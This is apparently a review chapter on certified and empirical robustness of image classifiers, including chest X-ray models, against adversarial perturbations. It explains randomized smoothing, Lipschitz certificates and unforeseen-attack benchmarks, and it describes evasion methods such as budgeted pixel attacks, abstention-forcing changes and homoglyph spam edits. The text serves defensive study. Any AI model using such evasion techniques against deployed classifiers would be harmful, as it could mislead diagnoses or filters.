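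The proof finds the classifier for which the share drops most. Among all classifiers that answer "pneumothorax" on a share p of the first cloud, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the direction of δ then matters, and the problem becomes one-dimensional. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards the boundary reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

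R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Any real classifier with the same p does at least as well as the worst one, so the certificate holds for every network, whatever its design or training. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a developer who knows only p cannot certify anything beyond this L2 ball, because for any perturbation larger than R, the smoothed answer of some classifier with the same p would change.

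Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the likely class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. The bound replaces p in the formula, and the procedure abstains if the bound is below one half. They set the confidence level so that the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1%.

### How large the certified set is

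With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. To reach that bound, the model must give the same answer on about 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies. The table applies this radius to a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

| Change to the image | L2 size | Within R = 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by half the full range | 0.50 | Yes |
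| Every pixel changed by 0.65 of a grey level | 0.57 | Yes |
| Every pixel changed by one grey level | 0.88 | No |
| An edge 100 pixels long, with half the full contrast, moved sideways by one pixel | 5 | No |
| A 10 by 10 patch changed completely | up to 10 | No |

A change of the largest certified size, spread evenly across the image, alters each pixel by about two-thirds of one grey level. Ma and colleagues reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0% by changing pixels by at most one grey level, so this certificate does not cover every attack of that size. It does cover any kind of change, including warps and generated textures, with a total L2 size below 0.58. Larger changes may also fail to fool the model, but there is no proof that they will.

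The random noise is far larger than any change it protects against. At σ = 0.25, its L2 size on this image is about 56, nearly a hundred times R. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but also makes the image harder to classify, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before losing the content needed to classify them.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower bound on p stays just below 1, so R cannot exceed about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. With 1,000 copies, the limit is about 0.62.

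In use, the system may receive an image that someone has already altered. If the alteration was smaller than R, the certificate around the altered image also covers the original, so the smoothed classifier gives both the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that alterations smaller than R do not change it.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures, against 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius R, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often abstains even though the certificate holds. In a hospital, this would send more cases to radiologists and could delay urgent ones.

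### Denoising before the vote

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids the need for this training by removing the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f.

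Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Each vote takes four steps:

1. The code finds the diffusion step at which σ² = (1 − α)/α, where α is the same quantity as in DiffPure.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and multiplies the result by √α, which gives the kind of noisy image that the diffusion model learned to clean.
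3. The diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single pass.
4. An ordinary classifier labels the estimate.

The code repeats this thousands of times, counts the answers and calculates R. A σ of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 equals 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, which gives an α of 0.8. DiffPure's typical setting on CIFAR-10 had an α of about 0.90, so the certified method adds more noise than DiffPure at this σ.

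Carlini and colleagues found that a single denoising pass gave higher accuracy than the usual chain of small steps. They suggest that the model already has all the available information about the image at the first pass, and that the noise added in later steps can only destroy some of it. One pass also takes much less computation, but certifying one image still takes about two minutes, because it requires 100,000 copies and they report a speed of 825 small images per second for CIFAR-10.

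The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second column shows how much each colour value would change if an attacker spread the whole radius evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

| L2 radius | Even change, in steps of 1/255 | Cohen and colleagues, % | Carlini and colleagues, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37 | 54.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12 | 13.1 |

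No single model achieves all the figures in a column, because the researchers chose the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' model for radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 82.8%, while the one for radius 3.0 had 60.0%. A hospital would have to choose one noise level before knowing the size of the attack.

Later work improved results in the middle of this range. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoises each copy and then smooths again around the result, using classifiers already trained for smoothing. It reports 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, up from 36.0% for the best earlier method. Stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy, but they cannot lower these certified figures, apart from the small chance that a certificate is false.

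### Certificates for medical images

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a lung or a tumour. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) published what they describe as the first certified results for this task in medicine. They made 100 noisy copies of each image, cleaned each copy with a diffusion model trained on everyday pictures, and took a vote at every pixel. As in the earlier method SegCertify, the system abstains at a pixel unless it can establish that the leading class's probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.75, which makes the radius 0.67σ. Because an image has many thousands of pixels, they also corrected for the chance that some votes were misleading.

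The main measure is the certified Dice score, which is 1 when the certified outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. The results below are for the best of the three networks on chest X-rays.

| Noise σ | Certified L2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
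| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The clavicles are the smallest of these structures, and their score fell from 0.78 to 0.28 as the radius grew. The score for a small tumour could fall in the same way, though Laousy and colleagues did not test one on X-rays. The score for skin lesions was still 0.77 at the largest radius, while the score for growths in colonoscopy images had already fallen to 0.45 at a radius of 0.34. The scores exclude pixels where the system abstained, and the abstentions around the clavicles spread as the noise increased, so the scores overstate how complete the outlines are.

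SegCertify's scores on the chest X-rays fell almost to zero at the highest noise level. The comparison favours Laousy and colleagues, because they ran SegCertify on networks trained with noise of only 0.25. Their own radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.67 spread evenly over a 512 by 512 greyscale X-ray is a third of one grey level per pixel.

In medical classification, a certificate that covers only the predicted class does not guarantee anything about the model's confidence. An attack could leave the class unchanged and still make a doubtful case look certain. *CalCErt* (2026) therefore certifies calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and describes this problem as previously unexplored in medical imaging.

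### MedRDF's noisy vote

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) adapts smoothing to protect medical classifiers without retraining them. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image, cleans each with a simple filter, classifies them and returns the majority answer. If the vote between the two leading classes is too close, it abstains. Xu and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays in three classes (COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal) and on skin photographs in seven classes, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels.

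On the X-rays, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.6% to 0%. MedRDF, using a median filter and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, had 91.6% accuracy on clean images and 91.2% under each attack. The same network with standard adversarial training kept about 62%.

These results are experimental, and MedRDF does not prove robustness. Its formal guarantee, Proposition 1, limits only the sampling error. A vote among 10,000 copies of an image is unlikely to return a different class from a vote among infinitely many copies. The proposition gives no radius within which the majority class must stay the same, so an altered image could have a different majority class, and the vote would return that class even without sampling error. Cohen and colleagues prove the same kind of proposition for their prediction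 procedure, and need a separate theorem to certify a radius.

A developer could obtain a real certificate from the Gaussian-noise version of MedRDF by calculating a lower bound on the vote share and applying the formula for R. The formula does not apply to salt-and-pepper noise, which produced the results above.

The attack tests also look weak. In one setting, MedRDF's accuracy rose from 77.4% on clean X-rays to 89.4% under an attack with a budget of 16/255. A worst-case attacker could have left the images unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The attacks appear to have targeted the underlying network rather than the complete noisy vote.

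MedRDF also produces a confidence score for doctors, called the Robust Metric:

RM = K · (n_A − n_B) / n

Here K is the number of classes, n is the number of copies, and n_A and n_B are the votes for the two leading classes. If the three-class system gives 8,000 of 10,000 votes to COVID-19 and 1,500 to pneumonia, RM is 1.95. Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor should re-examine any X-ray with a score below 1. Of all clean X-rays, 7.2% were misclassified and scored below 1, while 1.4% were misclassified but scored 1 or higher. The score is useful for triage, but the same doubts about the attack tests apply to it.

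### Certificates without sampling and the results of 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is slow because each certificate needs thousands of classifications. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this smoothing's main weakness. Other methods calculate a certificate directly from the network.

One approach limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. Suppose the difference between any two class scores changes by at most L, a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between images. If the winning class leads every other class by at least m, no change to the image smaller than m/L can alter the answer. With a lead of 1.2 and L = 2, this certified radius is 0.6. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, a certificate requires only one pass through the network once L is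 known. The review adds that almost every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, attention layers aside. It is hard, however, to build networks whose constant is known and small enough to give useful radii.

These networks long performed poorly on large collections of images. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports scaling them to a billion parameters and improving certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier work by 8% at an L2 radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of 36/255. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, allows a change of only about a sixth of one grey level per pixel when spread evenly over the 224 by 224 greyscale image.

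Bound propagation can certify an L∞ budget by calculating, layer by layer, how far each value in the network could move if every pixel varied within the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a method of this kind that issues a certificate only if the correct class is sure to outscore every other class. It also uses randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, and measures certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25. Radii as small as those in the worked example were therefore still in use in November 2026.

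Changing the random noise can change the shape of the certified set. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual Gaussian noise certifies only L2 balls, which has led researchers to try other distributions. Laplace noise suits the L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all pixel changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. An attack within that radius could change three colour values through their full range. The method calculates the effect of noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, so its figures depend on how closely that version matches the real one and are not directly comparable with certificates from sampling the network itself.

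*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the result of the noisy vote in one pass, then calibrates the estimates so that they err on the low side. Certified accuracy stays close to that of full sampling. However, this kind of calibration relies on new inputs resembling the calibration images, and an attacker's images may not resemble them.

Speed and certified accuracy have improved, but each of these certificates still covers only a small set of inputs around an image. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that smoothing certifies only changes that an attacker adds to an input. Rotations usually change the pixels by far more than the certified radius allows.

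### Why no certificate can cover every harmless change

The ideal certificate would cover all changes that leave the correct diagnosis the same. To see what this would require, let N(x) be the perturbation set of an image x. The model's adversarial risk is

risk(f) = E(x, y) [ max over x′ in N(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where the last term is 1 if f gives the wrong answer and 0 if it gives the right one. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* allows N(x) to be any set that contains x. Now let it contain every image with the same correct answer as x.

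Suppose a classifier misses pneumothorax on just one image, z. The correct answer for z is pneumothorax, so z belongs to N(x) for every X-ray x that shows a pneumothorax. The attacker can replace any of these X-rays with z, so the classifier's robust accuracy on pneumothorax is 0%, even if it is right on every other image. When the attacker can make any label-preserving change, the risk is therefore zero if and only if the classifier is right on every image that has a correct answer.

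Proving such robustness would also require an exact rule that gives the correct diagnosis for every possible image. A developer who had that rule, and could compute it, could use it as the classifier. An attacker may be unable to replace a whole X-ray without someone noticing, so a smaller N(x) is often reasonable. Someone then has to state its limits, and the proof won't cover attacks outside them.

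### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Developers could instead try to certify several sets of changes at once, such as small L∞ changes, L1 changes and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this is impossible in some problems. They studied an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, usually equals the class. Each of d weak features has a small mean, +η or −η depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1.

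With η = 0.02, the sum of 10,000 weak features has a mean of +200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 reverses all the weak means and defeats a classifier that uses the sum, but barely affects x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ completely but can move the sum by only 2. Resisting either attack therefore requires the classifier to rely on features that are vulnerable to the other.

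Tramèr and Boneh proved that with these budgets every classifier has an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. They found nearly the same conflict between L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on real images showed a milder conflict. Training for several kinds of attack usually produced 5% to 10% extra error compared with training for each one separately. A network for handwritten digits, trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, seemed robust to gradient-based attacks but kept only 52% accuracy under attacks that do not use gradients. They caution that their artificial task is much simpler than real data. The theorem rules out a method that works for every problem, but some medical tasks may have features that resist all the relevant attacks.

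An attacker can also combine weaker versions of two attacks. If a linear classifier is robust to two sets of L∞, L1 or L2 changes, it is also robust to such mixtures of them. But mixing L∞ noise with rotation can be stronger than either attack alone, so separate certificates for the two would not cover the mixture.

### How much abstention can add

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that letting a system abstain on suspicious images gives only a limited advantage, even though recognising such an image seems easier than diagnosing it. If a system answers a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly answers every altered image within a distance ε of x, then it can be used to build a classifier that never abstains and is correct on every altered image within ε/2.

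If the system rejects an altered image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and gives the system's answer for that image. The clean image is within that distance, so at least one such image exists. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, so the system's answer for it is correct. The search would take far too long for a real network, but it needs no extra training data. A similar argument works in the other direction, so robust detection at ε and robust classification at ε/2 are equivalent apart from computing time.

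Tramèr used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12, the claimed detection rate implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Such a classifier might exist, since the construction may use unlimited computing time, but Tramèr considers it more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks. Certified results fit the theorem well. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and a separate certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

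The factor of two can still help a hospital that has radiologists to take over rejected cases. Suppose the system answers only when it can certify a radius of 0.58, and it answers correctly on the original X-ray. An attacker then alters the X-ray by less than 1.16. If the system also certifies the altered image, the image halfway between the two is within 0.58 of each, so both must get the same answer. If it can't certify the altered image, a radiologist reads it instead. This doubles the protected distance, but the system has to calculate a certificate for every patient, and a 10 by 10 patch is still far outside that distance. The equivalence may not extend to patches, because the usual measure of patch size does not behave like a distance.

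### A bound from one set of attacks to another

Training against one set of attacks may still limit the damage from a larger set. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal give conditions under which it does. They call the set used in training S and the larger set available to the attacker T. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. The variation of h over a set N is the average, over images, of the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions:

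V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

If the loss changes by at most C for each unit of distance between features, then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ C · V(h, T)

The bound holds because the worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so the variation limits how far apart their features can be. For example, if C = 1 and the variation is 0.3, moving from the known attacks to the larger set raises the average worst-case loss by at most 0.3.

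A developer cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T, so the bound is usable only if variation over S limits variation over T. Dai and colleagues call the function that sets this limit an expansion function. They prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when the sets are balls in L∞, L2 and similar distances. If S contains only the unaltered image, its variation is always zero, so in general no expansion function exists. For neural networks, they measured the variation of 315 saved models for each training set, on pairs of L∞ and L2 sets, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded every measurement. This is encouraging for those sets but isn't a proof, and a patch or a generated texture may behave differently.

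The theory led to variation regularisation, which adds λ · V(h, S) to the adversarial training loss. During training, PGD searches for two altered versions of each image whose features are as far apart as possible, and the network learns to bring those features closer together. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on L∞ attacks had 2.48% accuracy when an attacker could use whichever of L∞, L2, StAdv and colour changes worked best on each image. Regularisation raised this to 12.59%, but reduced clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%.

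The method worked better with perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes using a learned measure of how different two images look. At one setting, accuracy against the worst of the four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. However, accuracy against the more familiar L∞ attacks fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

The bound applies to the average loss, not to the answer on a particular patient's image as a certificate does. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and can poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack.

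## Benchmarks that keep the test attacks out of training

When no proof covers an attack, researchers can estimate by experiment how well a defence protects against it. They build the defence using some attacks and test it against others that they know well but kept out of its development.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes this design with two sets of attacks, those that can occur in use and those that the developer may use. The sets are identical for a developer with full knowledge. A developer with partial knowledge has only some of the attacks that can occur, and one with no knowledge has none of them, for example when the developer prepares for invisible changes but the attacker uses a visible patch. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because attackers can still use attacks that the developer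 already knows. *Position Paper* (2024) adds a setting in which new attacks keep arriving after deployment.

The restriction applies to choosing a model as well as to training it. A developer who builds ten defences and keeps the one that does best on the test attacks has used those attacks, even if no network was trained on them.

### ImageNet-UA in 2019

Kang and colleagues designed ImageNet-UA to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. The 2019 version uses 100 ImageNet classes and six test attacks, which make L1 changes, warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. In each case the attacker searches for the most damaging version, for example by adjusting the brightness of each snowflake to best mislead the network.

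Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each defence with networks trained on the test attack itself. For an attack A, they chose six distortion sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, and calculated

UAR(A) = 100 × [sum of Acc(A, ε_k)] / [sum of ATA(A, ε_k)]

Acc is the accuracy of the defence being tested, and ATA is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained against A. If ATA averages 50% over the six sizes and Acc averages 25%, the UAR is 50. mUAR is the mean UAR over the six test attacks. Both scores are relative, so a UAR of 88 means that the defence's average accuracy is 88% of the average ATA, not that the model classifies 88% of attacked images correctly.

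The table gives results for one network design, with budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR on L∞ attacks | mUAR on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ (16) and L2 (4,800) together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

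Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on L∞ attacks by 16 points but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks by 10.5 points. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the model that was worse on average against unforeseen attacks. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best mUAR by only 0.2.

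AugMix, which uses no attacks and instead randomly mixes simple alterations of the training images, also helped. It raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy, but its mUAR was still less than half that of L2 adversarial training.

### The 2023 version and UA2

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, later published by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024), has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that turns an image x and a list of adjustable numbers δ into an altered image. The "wood" attack, for instance, overlays rings like those in a tree trunk, and δ controls their pattern. PGD searches for the most damaging δ within a budget, just as it searches for pixel changes in an ordinary L∞ attack.

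Eight of the attacks form the test: JPEG, elastic warping, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixelation, snow and Gabor noise. The score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy or UA2, is the model's mean accuracy over them:

UA2 = (1/8) · [sum over the eight attacks A of Acc(A, ε_A)]

Here ε_A is a fixed budget for each attack, and the main results use the middle of three levels. Developers cannot use the eight test attacks, but they may tune their defences on the other eleven. The attacker has white-box access.

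UA2 and mUAR are not comparable. UA2 is a plain accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at one budget per attack, while mUAR is a ratio on 100 classes over six budgets. The two test sets share only four attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) | Lowest of the eight (%) | Highest of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, kaleidoscope) | 6.3 (wood) |
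| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 (kaleidoscope) | 23.9 (wood) |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (kaleidoscope) | 39.7 (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 (kaleidoscope) | 52.6 (JPEG) |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 (snow) | 46.2 (kaleidoscope) |

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training. However, for ResNet-50, a standard image network, the advantage of L2 training comes entirely from the JPEG attack, on which the L2-trained network scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%.

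DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled images, had the highest score, 27.7%, without any adversarial training. That score may be too high. Under ordinary L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD but 0.0% against the stronger AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the UA2 attacks also search with PGD, a better search might reduce DINOv2's score much more than the others.

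A test with random fog, blur or compression can also favour the model that is weaker against an attacker. When Kang and colleagues applied the distortions with random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one 43.2%. When they searched for the worst settings, the ordinary model fell to 1.6% and the L2-trained one to 13.9%.

Kang and colleagues also combined adversarial training with PixMix, a method that uses no attacks and instead mixes complex pictures, such as fractals, into the training images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, L∞ training alone scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. The combination also had clean accuracy about two points higher than L∞ training alone. This is good evidence that the two kinds of defence can complement each other, at least on small photographs.

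In a separate study, human raters labeled images to check whether the distortions left the correct answers unchanged. They chose the right label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The exception was glitch, where they labeled 80.2% of images correctly and marked another 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Some errors under glitch may therefore occur because the image no longer has a clear answer.

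### Training against a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training tries to cover many kinds of attack with one broad perturbation set. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted the set to contain every change that people cannot see. Nobody can calculate that set exactly, so they used a neural network to estimate how different two images look. The distance, called LPIPS, is

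d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

where φ(x) lists the activity in the network's layers after scaling, so that no layer dominates because of its size. Training then follows the usual min-max form, but the attacker may make any change with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A slight warp can have a small LPIPS distance, so the set includes changes that a small L∞ or L2 budget excludes.

To test this distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original image and then an altered one, each for one second, and asked whether they were the same. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. The share of pairs they called different correlated strongly with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94) when the distance was computed with features from AlexNet, an older image network.

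The main results are for 100 ImageNet classes. Perceptual training used none of the five attacks in the middle columns. StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and ReColor changes colours. The "all five" column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under every one of the five attacks.

| Training, accuracy (%) | No attack | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
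| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Perceptual training did slightly worse than L2 training on L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, and much better on warping and colour changes. It was not very weak against any of the five attacks, so its result for all five is more than twice as high as that of L2 training.

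Laidlaw and colleagues also report mean accuracy on unseen attacks as 31.5% for L2 training and 46.4% for perceptual training, a lead of about 15 points. The L2 figure appears too low. For models trained on one of the five attacks, the published means match the sum of the other four scores divided by five. Dividing by four gives 39.2% for L2 training, so the lead is about 7 points. The error does not affect the figures for all five attacks.

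On CIFAR-10, perceptual training did about as well as training on all the test attacks. A network trained on the worst of four attacks at each step classified 21.4% of images correctly under all four, with 84.0% clean accuracy. A perceptually trained network reached 21.9% with 82.4% clean accuracy, in about a quarter of the training time. Another version reached 27.8%, but its clean accuracy fell to 71.6%.

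The perturbation set is so broad that training covers it poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Lagrangian perceptual attack to search the set more effectively. It raises the classification error while penalising any LPIPS distance beyond the limit ε. The attack reduced the perceptually trained ImageNet model's accuracy from 72.6% to 2.4%. The 32.5% accuracy therefore applies only to five particular attacks, and most of the images classified correctly under those attacks are still vulnerable to some other change that is about as visible. The set does not include visible patches.

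The UA2 results are less favourable to the method. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues measured UA2 scores of 26.2% for perceptual training and 25.0% for L2 training. Adding the variation regularisation of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### Averages and the worst attack

An average over eight attacks measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one at random. A real attacker can try all eight and use whichever works. The L2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.9%, but an attacker who always used kaleidoscope would reduce its accuracy to 0.3%, and one who chose the best attack for each image would reduce it to 0.3% or less.

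MultiRobustBench reports both the average and the worst case. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 tests. For each attack P they divided the defence's accuracy by the accuracy of the best model they could train for that attack:

CR(P) = 100 × acc(defence, P) / acc(best model for P)

This competitiveness ratio resembles UAR. Suppose the best models keep 60% accuracy under warping and 50% under colour changes, and a defence keeps 45% and 5%. Its ratios are 75 and 10, so its average is 42.5 and its worst case is 10. Dai and colleagues found that existing defences had made progress on the average, but in the worst case all 16 did worse than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

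MultiRobustBench's public leaderboard ranks defences separately by average and worst-case ratio, and lists the share of the test attacks that each defence saw in training. This share matters because the benchmark also accepts defences trained on its test attacks, and a high rank for one of those is little evidence that it resists unseen attacks.

Even the worst-case result covers only the attacks on the list. Kang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their benchmark does not guarantee robustness to all conceivable attacks. The choice of attacks also affects the ranking, as the JPEG result shows. There is no agreed way to draw a representative sample of future attacks. Once a list is public, developers can tune to it, deliberately or not, so its attacks gradually stop being unseen.

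### Changing only the budget

An attack can be unfamiliar only because it is larger or smaller than expected. A defence built for an L2 budget of 0.50 should not fail suddenly at 0.51. Dai and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a stability constant, the largest change in accuracy per unit change in attack strength near the attacks used in training.

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (September 2026) trained a separate network at each of five L∞ budgets and tested each one at all five. These are their CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD.

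| Training budget, accuracy (%) | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| One network, given the test budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |

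At its own training budget, each network scored best or within 0.2 points of the best. Underestimating the attack budget did more harm than overestimating it. A network trained for 1/255 but tested at 8/255 scored 22.6 points lower than one trained for 8/255, while the opposite mistake lowered the score by 6.5 points. In Kang and colleagues' 2019 results, however, training with a very large L∞ budget weakened the model against other kinds of change.

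The last row is Hou and Liu's own method. It adds a small module that rescales the network's internal features according to a stated budget, and its training draws on all five budgets. The method also did better than the separate networks at budgets missing from its training. At 7/255 it kept 51.4%, compared with 48.7% for the network trained at 8/255.

The method requires the attack budget as an input, and an attacker will not disclose it. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown budget to future work. With the input fixed at 8/255, mean accuracy over the five tests was still 73.1%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training at 8/255. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes. With a wide network, its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained for that budget.

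### Spam filters and families of attack

A spam study from the same month compared familiar and unfamiliar changes to text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) trained a spam filter built on the language model BERT with two attacks, one that inserts extra characters into a spam message and one that inserts invisible characters. The study then tested the filter on seven attacks it had not seen and compared the results with those of a filter trained on all nine.

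Five of the seven attacks left out of training also edit characters or spacing, so Salman and colleagues count them in the same family as inserted characters. On these, the filter trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points behind the one trained on all nine. Homoglyphs, which belong to a different family, replace a letter with one from another script that looks the same but has a different character code, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The filter trained on two attacks detected 79.7% of spam altered this way, 19.8 points less than the 99.5% detected by the filter trained on all nine.

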